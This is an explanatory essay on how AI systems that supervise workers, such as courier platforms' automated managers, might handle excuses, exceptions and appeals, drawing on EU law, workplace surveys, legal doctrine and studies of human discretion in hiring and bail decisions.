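# How an AI Supervisor Should Handle Exceptions and Appeals

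## AI systems that supervise people

An AI supervisor is an AI system with delegated power to assign work to people, evaluate them or penalise them. The operator is the company or body that deploys the system and answers for it. The worker is the person being supervised, who may be an employee or may be self-employed and find jobs through an app. AI supervisors are a form of algorithmic management, which the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines as software, with or without AI, that fully or partly automates the traditional tasks of human managers. Delivery and ride-hailing platforms were the first to rely on it heavily. It has since spread to conventional employers, especially in finance, information and communications, and transport, according to *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions.

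Work rules cannot cover every situation. When a driver misses a shift because of a flood, or a warehouse worker slows down after a death in the family, the usual rule produces a penalty that few people would defend. Facts that reduce blame or make the usual penalty inappropriate are called extenuating circumstances. A human supervisor can respond to them by waiving the penalty, asking someone higher up, or applying the rule and hearing the complaint afterwards. An operator that uses software to supervise people has to decide in advance which of these the software may do.

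### What the authority consists of

Assigning work means deciding who gets which task, client or shift. Evaluating means judging how well people do it, based on delivery times, customer ratings or the tone of a phone call. Penalising means making an adverse decision, one that leaves the worker worse off, such as a warning, lost shifts, suspension or dismissal. On a platform, the most serious penalty is usually deactivation, which means suspending or closing a worker's account and ending their access to paid work.

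In practice the three overlap. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's science service, groups cancelling shifts over low performance scores with evaluation, but for the worker who loses the shift it is a penalty. Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) describes a similar case. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo over a system that cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of sickness or a strike.

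Authority also has to be divided. Typically, the operator sets the rules and decides which penalties the AI system may impose, human managers approve or override decisions and hear complaints, and the system does the rest. People inside firms often find this division unclear. When the OECD surveyed managers who use such tools, their most common concern, cited by 28%, was unclear accountability after a wrong decision.

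An AI supervisor can have three degrees of authority over a decision. It may recommend, leaving the decision to a human manager. It may decide subject to review, in which case a person routinely checks the decision and can change it. Or it may decide and act, for example by closing a worker's account, in which case a human looks at the case only if the worker manages to reach one.

An AI supervisor can have more authority over some decisions than others. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has an AI agent named Luna running Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Luna reports in *On Running a Real Business* that it changed staff schedules without prior human approval but immediately referred a broken checkout tool to its "Board". When the shop dismissed a worker, Luna only recommended the dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to The Next Web's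 *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Andon Labs is the formal employer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes the company's promise, qualified with "For now", that nobody's livelihood there depends on an AI's judgment alone.

Human review here means that a person with the information, time and authority to change a decision examines it. The operator's label for the arrangement does little to establish whether this happens. A manager with forty recommendations to clear before lunch may simply sign them all, which in effect leaves the decisions to the software. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 addresses this problem by covering systems that "take or support" decisions, from allocating jobs to terminating accounts, so a platform cannot escape it by calling the output advice. The directive also requires platforms to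 give their human overseers the competence, training and authority to override the software, and it protects those overseers from dismissal for doing their job.

Simet and Bacciarelli explain that under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or fire a platform worker. They also report that Uber received a Dutch fine of €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. The directive depends on national laws, and just before the 2 December 2026 deadline only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted theirs. The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) asks the Commission for a law covering all workers that would require humans to make all decisions on hiring, dismissal, pay and discipline. For now, most applications assist human managers and do not fully automate their decisions,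 according to a study for the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS, 2025).

### From thresholds to conversations

Older platform software compares a number with a threshold. It logs when a delivery arrived, compares that with the promised time, and adds one to a counter if the delivery was late. When the count for the past 30 days reaches the limit, the software closes the account. It doesn't consider why a delivery was late. A worker can write to customer support, but the message doesn't affect the counter. An advantage of this method is that anyone with the log can check the result. It also fits the European Union's directive well, because platforms must disclose the grounds for suspensions, the main parameters their systems use and the relative importance of each, and for a counter all of this fits in one line of text.

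Developers can also build a different kind of supervisor using a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. They can build the model into an agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as email or a scheduling system. Such an agent can read a worker's message, ask when the emergency began, compare the answer with the delivery log and judge whether the account is consistent. It is much harder to state the "relative importance" of each factor in that judgement than to publish a limit of three.

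Researchers have begun to build agents that assign work and evaluate workers. *StaffPro* (2025) presents one that allocates tasks to staff and keeps an updated profile of each worker, drawn from several sources of information. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) reports tests of "manager agents", built on OpenAI's GPT-5, that assigned tasks to human and AI workers in 20 workflows. One version used reasoning to choose each action, another assigned every task at the start, and a third picked its type of action at random. All three struggled to reach the goal, finish quickly and respect the constraints at the same time. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models may well do better. Neither project dealt with discipline, where a mistake can cost someone their income.

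Software that reads excuses also faces a legal problem that simple counting systems did not have. The European Union's Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to use automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to infer anyone's state of health. Many good excuses involve illness, grief or exhaustion. If a worker says she was in hospital, the software does not need to infer it. It is less clear whether a model may consider the distress in her message.

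### How common it is

The first representative cross-country figures come from the OECD, which surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software, from drawing up schedules to sanctioning poor performance. In the United States, 90% said their firm used software for at least one of these purposes, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures are high partly because they include tools that only collect data about workers and tools that don't use AI. Sanctioning poor performance was one of the rarer uses. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had software for it, while 23% had software for rewarding good performance.

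Surveys of workers give lower figures than surveys of firms, as expected, because a firm counts as an adopter even if it uses one tool on only some of its staff. Eurofound, using a 2024 survey, reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the working hours of 10%. The Joint Research Centre, using its own 2024–2025 survey, reports that automated systems set the schedules of 24% of EU workers and allocate tasks to 21%. The European Parliament's resolution cites the same survey as Eurofound but puts monitoring at 26.5% and task allocation at 27.4%. Eurofound excluded the self-employed, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The resolution gives a range of one-quarter to 80% for the share of EU companies using at least one form of algorithmic management.

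Platform workers are the group most exposed. The Council of the EU's *Spotlight on digital platform workers in the EU* counts 28.3 million of them. The European Parliament's *Gig economy* page dates that figure to 2022 and says 43 million were expected by 2025. Simet and Bacciarelli give 43 million as the present number, but it began as a forecast. Some 93% of platform workers are classed as self-employed, about five million of them probably wrongly, and so lack employee protections. They can still be closely supervised. In a survey of people who do their platform work online, described in Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens.

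These figures show how many people work under some automated management. They do not separate language models from older software, so it is unclear how many of these people have a supervisor that could read an excuse.

### A courier with four late deliveries

Suppose a courier platform suspends anyone with three late deliveries in 30 days. One courier has four, but two were on the night her child went to hospital, and she said so in the app. Without those two she is under the limit, so whether she is suspended depends on whether they count.

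In one variant of the case she attaches a hospital document, and in the other the platform has only her word. The document can show that the child was in hospital that evening, but not that this made the deliveries late. Her word is also evidence, and it is stronger if she sent her message that night, before suspension was a prospect, than if she sent the same message a week later.

If the platform leaves her account open, it makes an exception, which is a decision not to apply a rule to a case that its wording covers. If the rule had said that deliveries during a family emergency do not count, sparing her would be applying the rule, and the only dispute would be over the facts. Escalation means that the AI supervisor passes her case to a human with the power to decide it. This can happen before any penalty, and she does not have to ask for it.

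Suppose instead that the platform suspends her. She may then appeal, which means asking for a decision already made to be reviewed and, if it is wrong, reversed. Contestation is broader and covers any challenge to the decision, the evidence or the rule itself, before or after the decision takes effect. She might dispute the time stamp on one of the other two deliveries, or argue that a limit of three in 30 days is too strict for couriers who work every day. An appeals form with a single box for "reason for lateness" gives her no way to raise either objection.

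### Two ways to fail

The platform imposes an undue penalty when it penalises someone it should have excused. The courier, for example, loses her income over a night when hardly anyone would have wanted her to keep delivering. The platform grants an undue excuse when it excuses someone at the expense of colleagues, customers or the rule. If the courier's story is false, customers waited for cold food and she faced no penalty, while a colleague who had three late deliveries and offered no excuse lost his account under the same rule. If other couriers learn that the hospital story works, more of them will use it, and the next parent with a sick child will find it harder to be believed.

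When the platform has the hospital document, the greater danger is penalizing the courier unfairly. When it has only her word, it also risks excusing her wrongly, and becoming stricter or more lenient reduces one error but increases the other. Better information can reduce both, so it matters that a language model, unlike a counter, can ask a question. But asking takes time, and the wait burdens the courier if the platform suspends her in the meantime, or its customers if it does not.

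Undue penalties are also easier to notice than wrongly accepted excuses. A suspended courier has reason to complain, but a courier whose false excuse was accepted will keep quiet, and her colleagues may never learn of it. The overturn rate, the share of appeals that reverse the decision, therefore gives some evidence of undue penalties and almost none of wrongly accepted excuses. It also leaves out penalized workers who gave up without appealing.

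People disagree about what the platform owes the courier. Supporters of uniform rules would apply the limit of three to everyone and write any acceptable excuses into the rule beforehand. Supporters of AI judgement would let the system hear her explanation and decide whether the usual penalty fits. Those who want a mandatory human decision would let software gather the facts but have a person decide whether she loses her account. Advocates of fair procedure care more about how the decision is made than who makes it. They borrow from due process, the legal requirement that a public body give a person notice and a chance to be heard before it takes something important from them.

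## The case for applying the same rule to everyone

Under uniform rules, a late courier loses her account unless her reason is on the operator's published list, no matter how sympathetic that reason is. Defenders of this approach admit that it will sometimes produce bad results, but they argue that a supervisor free to depart from the rules would produce more or worse ones.

### Why a rule should bind even where it fits badly

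Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that serves some purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. A limit of three late deliveries in 30 days has the same defect: it catches a reliable courier who had one bad night and misses a careless one who is late twice a month all year.

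A decision-maker can treat a rule as a rule of thumb and drop it whenever it fails to serve its purpose, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. Or she can apply the rule even then, because it is the rule. Schauer sometimes prefers this second approach, mainly because people make mistakes. Someone who may depart from a rule to avoid an injustice will sometimes misjudge what is just. Schauer asks whether it is immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. Anyone who looks closely at one of the six will see an injustice and wish the decision-maker had been free to prevent it, but the same freedom would have led to ten mistakes instead of six. The figures are illustrative, and Schauer also counts how much harm each mistake does, so six wrongful dismissals could still be worse than ten undeserved warnings.

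An operator might tell a language model to value consistency and to depart from the rule only when the reasons for departing outweigh the reasons against, hoping to combine the benefits of rules and case-by-case judgment. Schauer calls this approach rule-sensitive particularism. He objects that a decision-maker who misjudges cases may also misjudge how often she is wrong. The system's designer can therefore have good reason to forbid departures, even when one looks right to the person deciding the case.

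He also argues that adding an exception to a rule requires the power to change that rule. American law lets police carry out electronic surveillance without a court order only in certain listed emergencies, such as those involving national security or organised crime. An officer may have an excellent reason to listen in on some other suspect, but acting on an unlisted reason would mean revising the rule, which the officer has no power to do. By the same reasoning, an AI supervisor that excuses a courier for an unlisted reason has rewritten the operator's rule. The new rule may be better, but the operator never adopted it and other couriers cannot read it.

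Schauer thinks that whether rules are good depends on who is deciding, how often they make mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do, all of which one can try to measure.

### Noise

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gives a reason to expect errors from discretion even when nobody is prejudiced. It defines noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same, as distinct from bias, which is error in a consistent direction.

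Suppose three managers handle couriers with identical records and excuses, and the right penalty for each courier is a ten-day suspension. One manager gives five days, another gives ten and the third gives fifteen. Their average is right, so as a group they have no bias, but a courier's penalty depends on which manager opens her file. Statisticians often score such errors by squaring each one and taking the average, which here gives (25 + 0 + 25) ÷ 3, or about 16.7. A rule that gives everyone twelve days is always two days too long, but it scores 4, which is better than the managers' score because a lower score means less error.

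The rule does worse if the couriers' situations differ. If half of them deserve five days and the other half fifteen, the twelve-day rule scores (49 + 9) ÷ 2, or 29. Managers who can see the difference, but whose penalties still vary by five days either way, score 16.7 as before and beat the rule. Discretion is therefore worth having if cases differ a lot and the people deciding can recognize the differences.

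A counter that closes accounts at a fixed limit has no noise of this kind, although it applies any mistake in the limit to every worker. A single language model judging each excuse might also be more consistent than a group of managers. That would weaken the argument from noise, but only if the model judged the same facts the same way however a worker phrased them.

### Broken legs

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl used an example to describe the difficulty of telling cases apart. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction.

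Meehl accepted that such facts exist, but he worried that people who are free to overrule a formula see broken legs too often, and that most of what they see has little bearing on the outcome. A real broken leg is easy to check and close to decisive. A child's night in hospital comes fairly close to that standard, unlike a manager's feeling that a courier sounded sincere.

Two large studies examined how well people recognise these cases at work. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) used records from 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Because sites adopted the test at different times, the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25%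 longer, which mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, much of it spent in paid training.

The researchers then looked at the 445 managers who had the scores, and counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating while an applicant with a higher one went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions hired worse people. They should have hired better ones if they made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. When a manager's rate of exceptions was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, the workers that manager hired stayed for 6–7% less time. Some applicants whom managers passed over in favour of a red candidate were hired later, and they stayed 12–14% longer than the red hires. Managers didn't seem to be trading longer stays for faster work, since in the firms that recorded output per hour,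 more exceptions did not go with higher output.

The study was observational, and its records do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant turned the job down. The researchers compared managers at the same site with similar pools of applicants, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. Software scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct whatever her skill, so the researchers compared each judge's results with those the software would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained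 defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this by comparing stricter and more lenient judges.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The software did better than 90% of the judges, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events, becoming much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for serious violence.

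The remaining 10% of judges beat the software, which counts against uniform rules because it shows that some people do make good exceptions. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. But an operator that wanted to give discretion only to its best managers would first have to identify them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of skilled judges, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the skilled ones reliably.

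### From hiring and bail to discipline

A manager who decides on penalties is in some ways like these recruiters and judges. She handles many similar cases, has a standard answer available, and may depart from it because of a particular fact. She is probably not much better than they were at distinguishing relevant facts from distracting ones.

But hiring and bail decisions rest on predictions that later events can test, whereas no later event can show whether a courier deserved her suspension. If the platform spares her and she is late again in March, her excuse for January may still have been good. Bail judges in the city were also legally limited to one aim, preventing misconduct before trial. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing judges may pursue several aims, which makes it hard to measure whether their discretion helps. Discipline is closer to sentencing, because an operator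 may want to deter lateness, treat couriers fairly and keep good ones.

The quality of the standard answer also varies. The hiring test and the risk score were both built from data on how earlier workers and defendants had turned out, while a limit of three late deliveries may just be a number somebody picked. People's poor record at overruling tested predictions is therefore weak evidence of how well they would overrule a crude threshold.

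The two studies also don't show what happens when a decision-maker listens to an explanation and asks questions about it. The bail judges generally made up their minds from the paperwork before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that managers' judgement may be more valuable in jobs with more complex tasks. The studies are good evidence against trusting hunches about strangers, but weaker evidence against letting a depot manager excuse a courier she has known for three years. Neither study tested language models.

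### Who gains when pleading works

Discretion gives workers a reason to invent excuses, which makes honest workers harder to believe. A published list of accepted reasons makes inventing a story less rewarding because only certain facts count, but a dishonest worker can also learn from it which document to forge.

Supporters of uniform rules also argue that discretion can be unfair to honest workers who don't present their case well. Suppose two couriers spend the same night in the same hospital. One writes fluent English, explains the sequence of events and attaches a discharge letter. The other writes "child sick, sorry" in her second language and never thought to ask for a letter. A supervisor with discretion will probably find the fluent courier more convincing. Discretion meant to help the unlucky would then mostly help people who are confident and keep their paperwork. Over thousands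 of cases, this could steadily disadvantage migrants and anyone who finds it hard to ask for mercy.

This is a prediction about how people would behave, and the hiring and bail studies did not test it. The nearest support in them is psychological research cited by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that interviewers are often overconfident about their ability to read candidates. Language models may be open to persuasion too. Workers can now ask a chatbot to write their excuse, which helps those who write badly but makes a well-written message weaker evidence.

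The argument also counts against some lists of accepted excuses. A rule that accepts only hospital letters favours people who have them. To be fair to the less fluent courier, the operator has to accept evidence that almost anyone can produce, such as a record of pressing an emergency button in the app on the night itself.

### The courier under a uniform rule

Suppose the courier platform's rule excuses late deliveries only on days when the courier or her child was in hospital, provided she uploads a hospital document with that date. The courier with the document has two of her four late deliveries removed and keeps her account. The AI supervisor does not have to decide whether the hospital visit made her late. Another courier might have left his child with a grandparent at the hospital and been late for a different reason, and he would be excused too. Supporters of the rule accept this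 drawback because it avoids the need to investigate.

The platform suspends the courier who has four late deliveries and no proof of her explanation, even if she is telling the truth. A better rule could avoid this without requiring anyone to judge her honesty. For example, the platform could allow every courier one emergency evening every three months, reported in the app that night, with no proof required. She would keep her account. Some couriers would claim an emergency falsely, but each could do so only once a quarter. The platform would be relaxing its limit by a known amount, on the same terms for everyone.

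### Hardships that nobody listed

No list of exceptions will cover everything. Someone listing acceptable excuses for late couriers is unlikely to think of the one who waited for an ambulance because a customer had collapsed at the door. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's claim that nobody can state all the exceptions to a legal rule. Schauer agrees that even a rule that seems perfectly suited to its purpose may work badly in circumstances its makers could not have imagined. English courts go further and expect public bodies to consider exceptions to their own policies.

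Supporters of uniform rules reply that a bad result is a reason to change the rule for everyone. The operator adds "stopping to help in a medical emergency" to the list, publishes the change and reopens every past case it covers, including the one that exposed the gap. The next courier who stops to help then gets the same treatment without having to plead for it. A private exception for one courier would leave the rule unchanged for all the others, which is probably the best argument for handling unforeseen cases by changing the rule.

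Amending the rule after a bad result only works if the operator finds out about the result and acts quickly. A courier who has lost her income may not be able to wait a month for an amendment, and reopening her case later will not help her pay last month's rent on time. Operators also have less reason to amend a rule for a hardship that affects one worker in fifty thousand. As the list of exceptions grows, they will be tempted to replace it with a general phrase such as "serious personal emergency", which brings back the judgement that the list was supposed to remove. Schauer notes that a vague term can still give definite answers if the people using it share an understanding of what it covers, but couriers and a platform that communicate only through an app may not have that understanding.

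Schauer also describes a less rigid way of following rules, which he thinks is common in American law. A judge applies the rule unless there is a very strong reason not to, and she looks only briefly for such a reason instead of weighing every case afresh. She therefore accepts slightly unfair results but not outrageous ones. An operator could adopt this standard and still keep for itself the power to revise the rule. In an extreme case, the AI supervisor would withhold the penalty and send the case to the people who write the rules.

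## The case for letting the AI weigh individual circumstances

A courier who waits for an ambulance with a collapsed customer is late for the next delivery, and probably no list of accepted excuses covers her. Supporters of uniform rules would amend the list and reopen her case. Supporters of AI judgement want the AI supervisor to accept her reason that same evening and drop the penalty. They see such cases as a normal result of having rules, and think software that can read an explanation should be able to act on it.

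### Correcting a rule that is too general

Aristotle gave the classic version of this argument in the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observed that lawmakers have to write in general terms, but on some matters no general statement is always right, so they write for the usual case knowing that the result will sometimes be wrong. Whoever decides an unusual case should supply what the lawmaker would have said if present. Aristotle called this correction equity and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

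Equity in this sense is narrower than kindness, because the AI supervisor has to ask what the operator would have written if it had thought of the case. An operator that excuses hospital visits would almost certainly have excused the wait for an ambulance. But if the operator considered traffic jams and decided that couriers should plan for them, the AI supervisor should not excuse a courier who was stuck in traffic. This keeps the supervisor from inventing its own policy, but it also means the supervisor will be harsh if the operator is.

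Aristotle's approach also suggests a reply to Schauer, who argued that adding an exception requires the power to change the rule. The operator can share that power with the AI supervisor by writing a rule that suspends couriers after three late deliveries "unless they had a good reason of a kind we did not foresee", and authorising the supervisor to apply the last clause. Schauer's worry about mistakes remains, because the supervisor could misjudge which reasons qualify.

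### The duty to listen

English law lets public bodies follow strict policies as long as they remain willing to listen to new arguments. The leading case is the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). A gas company had spent over £4 million on cylinders that cost about £20 each, and it wanted government grants towards them. The ministry had a rule against paying grants on items that cost less than £25. The company argued that the ministry could not replace the discretion Parliament had given it with a rule. Lord Reid disagreed, holding that an authority that handles many similar applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it will still listen to "anyone with something new to say". The ministry's officials had considered the company's arguments, so they could refuse the grants.

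This duty is modest, since Lord Reid required neither an oral hearing nor a favourable answer. Older platform software would still fail to meet it, because a courier's message to customer support has no effect on the counter that closes her account. The system in the Bologna case against Deliveroo also made no allowance for why a rider had missed work.

An American case dealt more fully with how carefully an agency must consider a request for an exception. WAIT, a Chicago radio station, had to stop broadcasting at sunset because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserved its frequency at night for stations that could reach rural areas with no local radio. WAIT proposed an aerial that would point its signal away from those areas, and asked the FCC to waive the rule. The FCC returned the application, partly because the plan would break the rules. In *Wait Radio v. Federal Communications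 Commission* (1969), the federal appeals court in Washington pointed out that every waiver request involves breaking a rule. It held that a clear request with supporting data deserves a "hard look", and told the FCC to reconsider, but did not decide that WAIT should get its waiver. A dissenting judge thought the FCC had already looked hard enough, since the station's own application showed interference over some 70,700 square miles.

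The court also argued that waivers protect a rule. People are more likely to undermine a rule that ignores hardship, and a limited "safety valve" lets the agency enforce the rule more strictly the rest of the time. A depot manager who finds the limit of three late deliveries cruel may quietly stop recording some late deliveries. She has less reason to do so if she can get a deserving courier excused openly. The court's condition was that agencies grant exceptions only under a stated standard.

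Both doctrines bind public bodies, and a private platform does not owe its couriers the same duty. Neither court considered whether software could listen to applicants on an official's behalf. Supporters of AI judgement borrow the courts' reasoning and add an argument about workload. Lord Reid accepted firm policies partly because a large ministry may already have dealt with a "multitude of similar applications". A platform with 100,000 couriers has the same problem, since its managers cannot read every excuse before every penalty. A language model can read each message when it arrives, in most widely spoken languages, and ask follow-up questions at any hour. This is probably the best reason for giving the task to an AI system instead of a person.

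An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, uses the dismissal of Ibrahim Diallo to make a similar argument. A former manager had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. Automated systems then disabled his pass and login, and security staff walked him out of the building, while his managers could not explain or overrule the decision. The article attributes the failure to the absence of AI, because software that understood how personnel rules apply to real situations might have caught the error. An automatic email asking a manager to confirm the dismissal would probably have caught it too, so the case is better evidence against rigid software than for AI judgement.

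The bail study by Angelova and colleagues offers some firmer support, since the few judges who beat the software gave more weight than the other judges did to circumstances such as mental health and money.

### Giving the judgement a structure

A supervisor that weighs circumstances does not have to rely on a general impression. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears appeals from US federal employees, drew up a list of considerations in the case of *Douglas v. Veterans Administration* (1981). It summarised earlier rulings in twelve factors for judging whether a penalty for misconduct was reasonable. As MSPB's *Determining the Penalty* sets them out, they cover:

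1. how serious the offence was, how it related to the job, and whether it was deliberate or repeated;
2. the employee's rank, type of job and contact with the public;
3. any earlier discipline;
4. the employee's work record, including length of service and dependability;
5. the effect on the employee's performance and on supervisors' confidence;
6. consistency with penalties for other employees who did similar things;
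7. consistency with the agency's table of penalties, if it has one;
8. how widely known the offence became and whether it hurt the agency's reputation;
9. how clearly the agency had told the employee about the rule;
10. the employee's potential for rehabilitation;
11. mitigating circumstances, such as unusual tension at work, mental impairment, harassment or provocation;
12. whether a different sanction would be enough to deter a repeat.

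The factors have no fixed weights. The board used them to check whether managers had stayed within reasonable limits, not to choose the penalty it preferred.

MSPB's *Determining the Appropriate Penalty for Federal Employees Charged With Misconduct* (2026) replaced the requirement to go through all twelve factors with a review of "the totality of the circumstances". Employees can still rely on any of the twelve that matters to their case. The rule took effect on 5 October 2026, and appeals already pending on that date stay under the old framework, according to FedManager's *MSPB Finalizes Rule Overhauling Federal Employee Discipline Appeals*.

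Other changes mean that some employees can no longer bring such an appeal. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, proposed a new job category called Schedule Policy/Career in 2025 and finalised it in 2026. Under the final rule, employees whose positions move into that category lose the usual disciplinary procedures and appeals. Wagner (2026) reports in *OPM finalizes 'Nixonian' rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings* that a further rule lets OPM remove employees across the government over suitability and conduct, and closes most routes of appeal.

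The dispute over the twelve factors is relevant to designing an AI supervisor because it concerns whether a list improves judgement or replaces it. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, called the review a "checkbox process" in which managers lose cases because they failed to document each factor in enough detail, according to Federal News Network's *Three proposed changes to the process to remove federal employees* (2026). MSPB agreed, arguing that it had always described the list as flexible but that agencies still treated it as a compulsory form after four decades. Opponents feared that managers would now skip inconvenient factors. One wrote that "a standard that requires nothing in particular protects nothing in particular". Several others objected that a vague standard favours the agency, which controls the records. MSPB replied that the agency must prove its penalty reasonable and that employees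 can demand its records during an appeal.

A courier usually has much weaker means of getting records out of a platform, so the opponents' argument is stronger there than in the civil service. But the complaint about box-ticking is stronger too, because a language model can write a fluent paragraph under all twelve headings for any case, and readers would learn little from the completed form about how the model reached its decision. An operator could instead require the AI supervisor to name the few considerations that changed the result and to answer every point the courier raised.

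Labour arbitration offers a stricter model. Many American union contracts allow an employer to discipline a worker only for "just cause", and an independent arbitrator settles disputes over whether the employer had it. In the 1960s the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty proposed seven tests that remain influential, though arbitrators may use others. Did the employer warn the worker of the consequences? Was the rule reasonable? Did the employer investigate before punishing the worker, and was the investigation fair? Did it find substantial evidence? Had the employer treated other workers the same way? Did the penalty fit the offence and the worker's record?

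For Daugherty, a single "no" normally meant that the employer lacked just cause, but under the Douglas factors a long, clean record can make up for a fairly serious offence. An AI supervisor could combine the two approaches by ruling out any penalty if the platform never warned the courier or never asked for her side, and otherwise weighing the remaining considerations against each other.

### Judging an excuse step by step

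These legal traditions suggest a six-step procedure. The courier whose child went to hospital is again the example, in one version with the hospital document and in another with only her word.

Before it judges a courier, the AI supervisor tells her which deliveries it has counted and what penalty may follow, and asks whether she has an explanation. MSPB explains that federal agencies must similarly tell an employee which factors they will consider in setting the penalty and let her respond, or the action cannot stand. Asking also helps workers who explain themselves poorly. A courier who writes only "child sick, sorry" may do much better if the software asks when the child fell ill and whether she was on a delivery at the time.

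The AI supervisor then checks her answer against records the platform already has. Suppose the hospital document gives an admission time of 21:40, but the first late order was due at 19:00. A uniform rule that accepts any hospital document with the right date would excuse both deliveries anyway. The AI supervisor can ask what happened earlier. She replies that the childminder rang at 18:45 and she went home first, and the delivery log shows her turning back at about that time. In the variant without a document, the log shows that she messaged the platform at 20:10 and then stayed offline until the next afternoon, which is consistent with her account but also with other explanations.

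How much further proof the platform should ask for depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that her account is true, *H* the harm of suspending her if it is true, and *h* the harm of excusing her if it is false. The expected harm is *pH* if the platform suspends her and (1 − *p*)*h* if it excuses her, so excusing her is better whenever *p* is greater than *h*/(*H* + *h*). If a wrongful suspension does nine times as much harm as a wrongful excuse, the threshold is 1/10, and the platform should excuse her unless it is at least 90% sure that her account is false. If the penalty were only a warning and the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 1/2.

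These ratios are judgements, and *h* rises if other couriers learn that an unproved story works. Still, the calculation contradicts the intuition that a heavier penalty justifies stricter demands on the worker. The courier with the document has already given enough proof. The AI might ask the courier without one just once whether she has any other evidence, such as a text from the childminder, and accept "no" as an answer.

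The next step is to compare the case with similar past ones, as both the sixth Douglas factor and the just-cause tests require. If the platform last month excused a courier who reported his mother's fall without a document, it should excuse this one too, unless it can name a relevant difference. The comparison has to include claims that the platform refused, or the platform will seem more lenient than it was. Relying on past decisions can also repeat old mistakes. If managers used to disbelieve couriers who wrote poor English, a model that follows their decisions will do the same.

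The AI supervisor then chooses the mildest response that deals with the problem. But in guidance reproduced in FEDweek's *Issue Briefs*, OPM now tells agencies not to make the least serious adequate penalty their default, on the grounds that this limits managers' ability to impose the maximum. That concern is reasonable for theft or violence, where the first offence may justify dismissal, but a platform loses little by starting with a mild penalty for late deliveries.

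For the courier with the document, the AI supervisor removes two late deliveries from the count, which leaves her with two and no penalty. It does the same for the courier without one, but tells her that it will require some evidence if she reports another emergency within three months. The second case would be harder if the courier had first mentioned the hospital a week later and the log showed her making deliveries across the city all evening. The AI supervisor should then ask her about the discrepancy. If she cannot explain it, the late deliveries still count, and a short suspension would be enough.

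Finally, the AI records its reason when it makes the decision. The D.C. Circuit refused to let the FCC's lawyers supply reasons on appeal that the agency itself had not given. A useful entry would be short: "Two deliveries excused. Message sent the same night, log consistent, no document requested because suspension was at stake." A language model's stated reason may not match what produced its answer, so the operator cannot rely on such entries alone to learn how its system decides.

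For the courier with the document, all this work produces the same result as a simple list of excuses. The courier without a document keeps her account, but she would also have kept it under a rule that allowed everyone one emergency evening every three months. The procedure matters most for someone like the courier who waited for the ambulance, because neither rule would necessarily have covered that case.

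### Inconsistency that nobody can see

Anyone with the log can check whether a counter treated two couriers alike, but when a model weighs excuses, each courier sees only her own result. The model might accept one parent's excuse and reject another's on nearly identical facts, and neither would find out. Opponents of the MSPB rule argued that open-ended weighing by human managers also makes unequal treatment harder to detect. The board answered that "uniformity of recitation is not uniformity of treatment". That is a fair reply about a list of factors that managers merely repeat, but it does not apply to a numerical limit.

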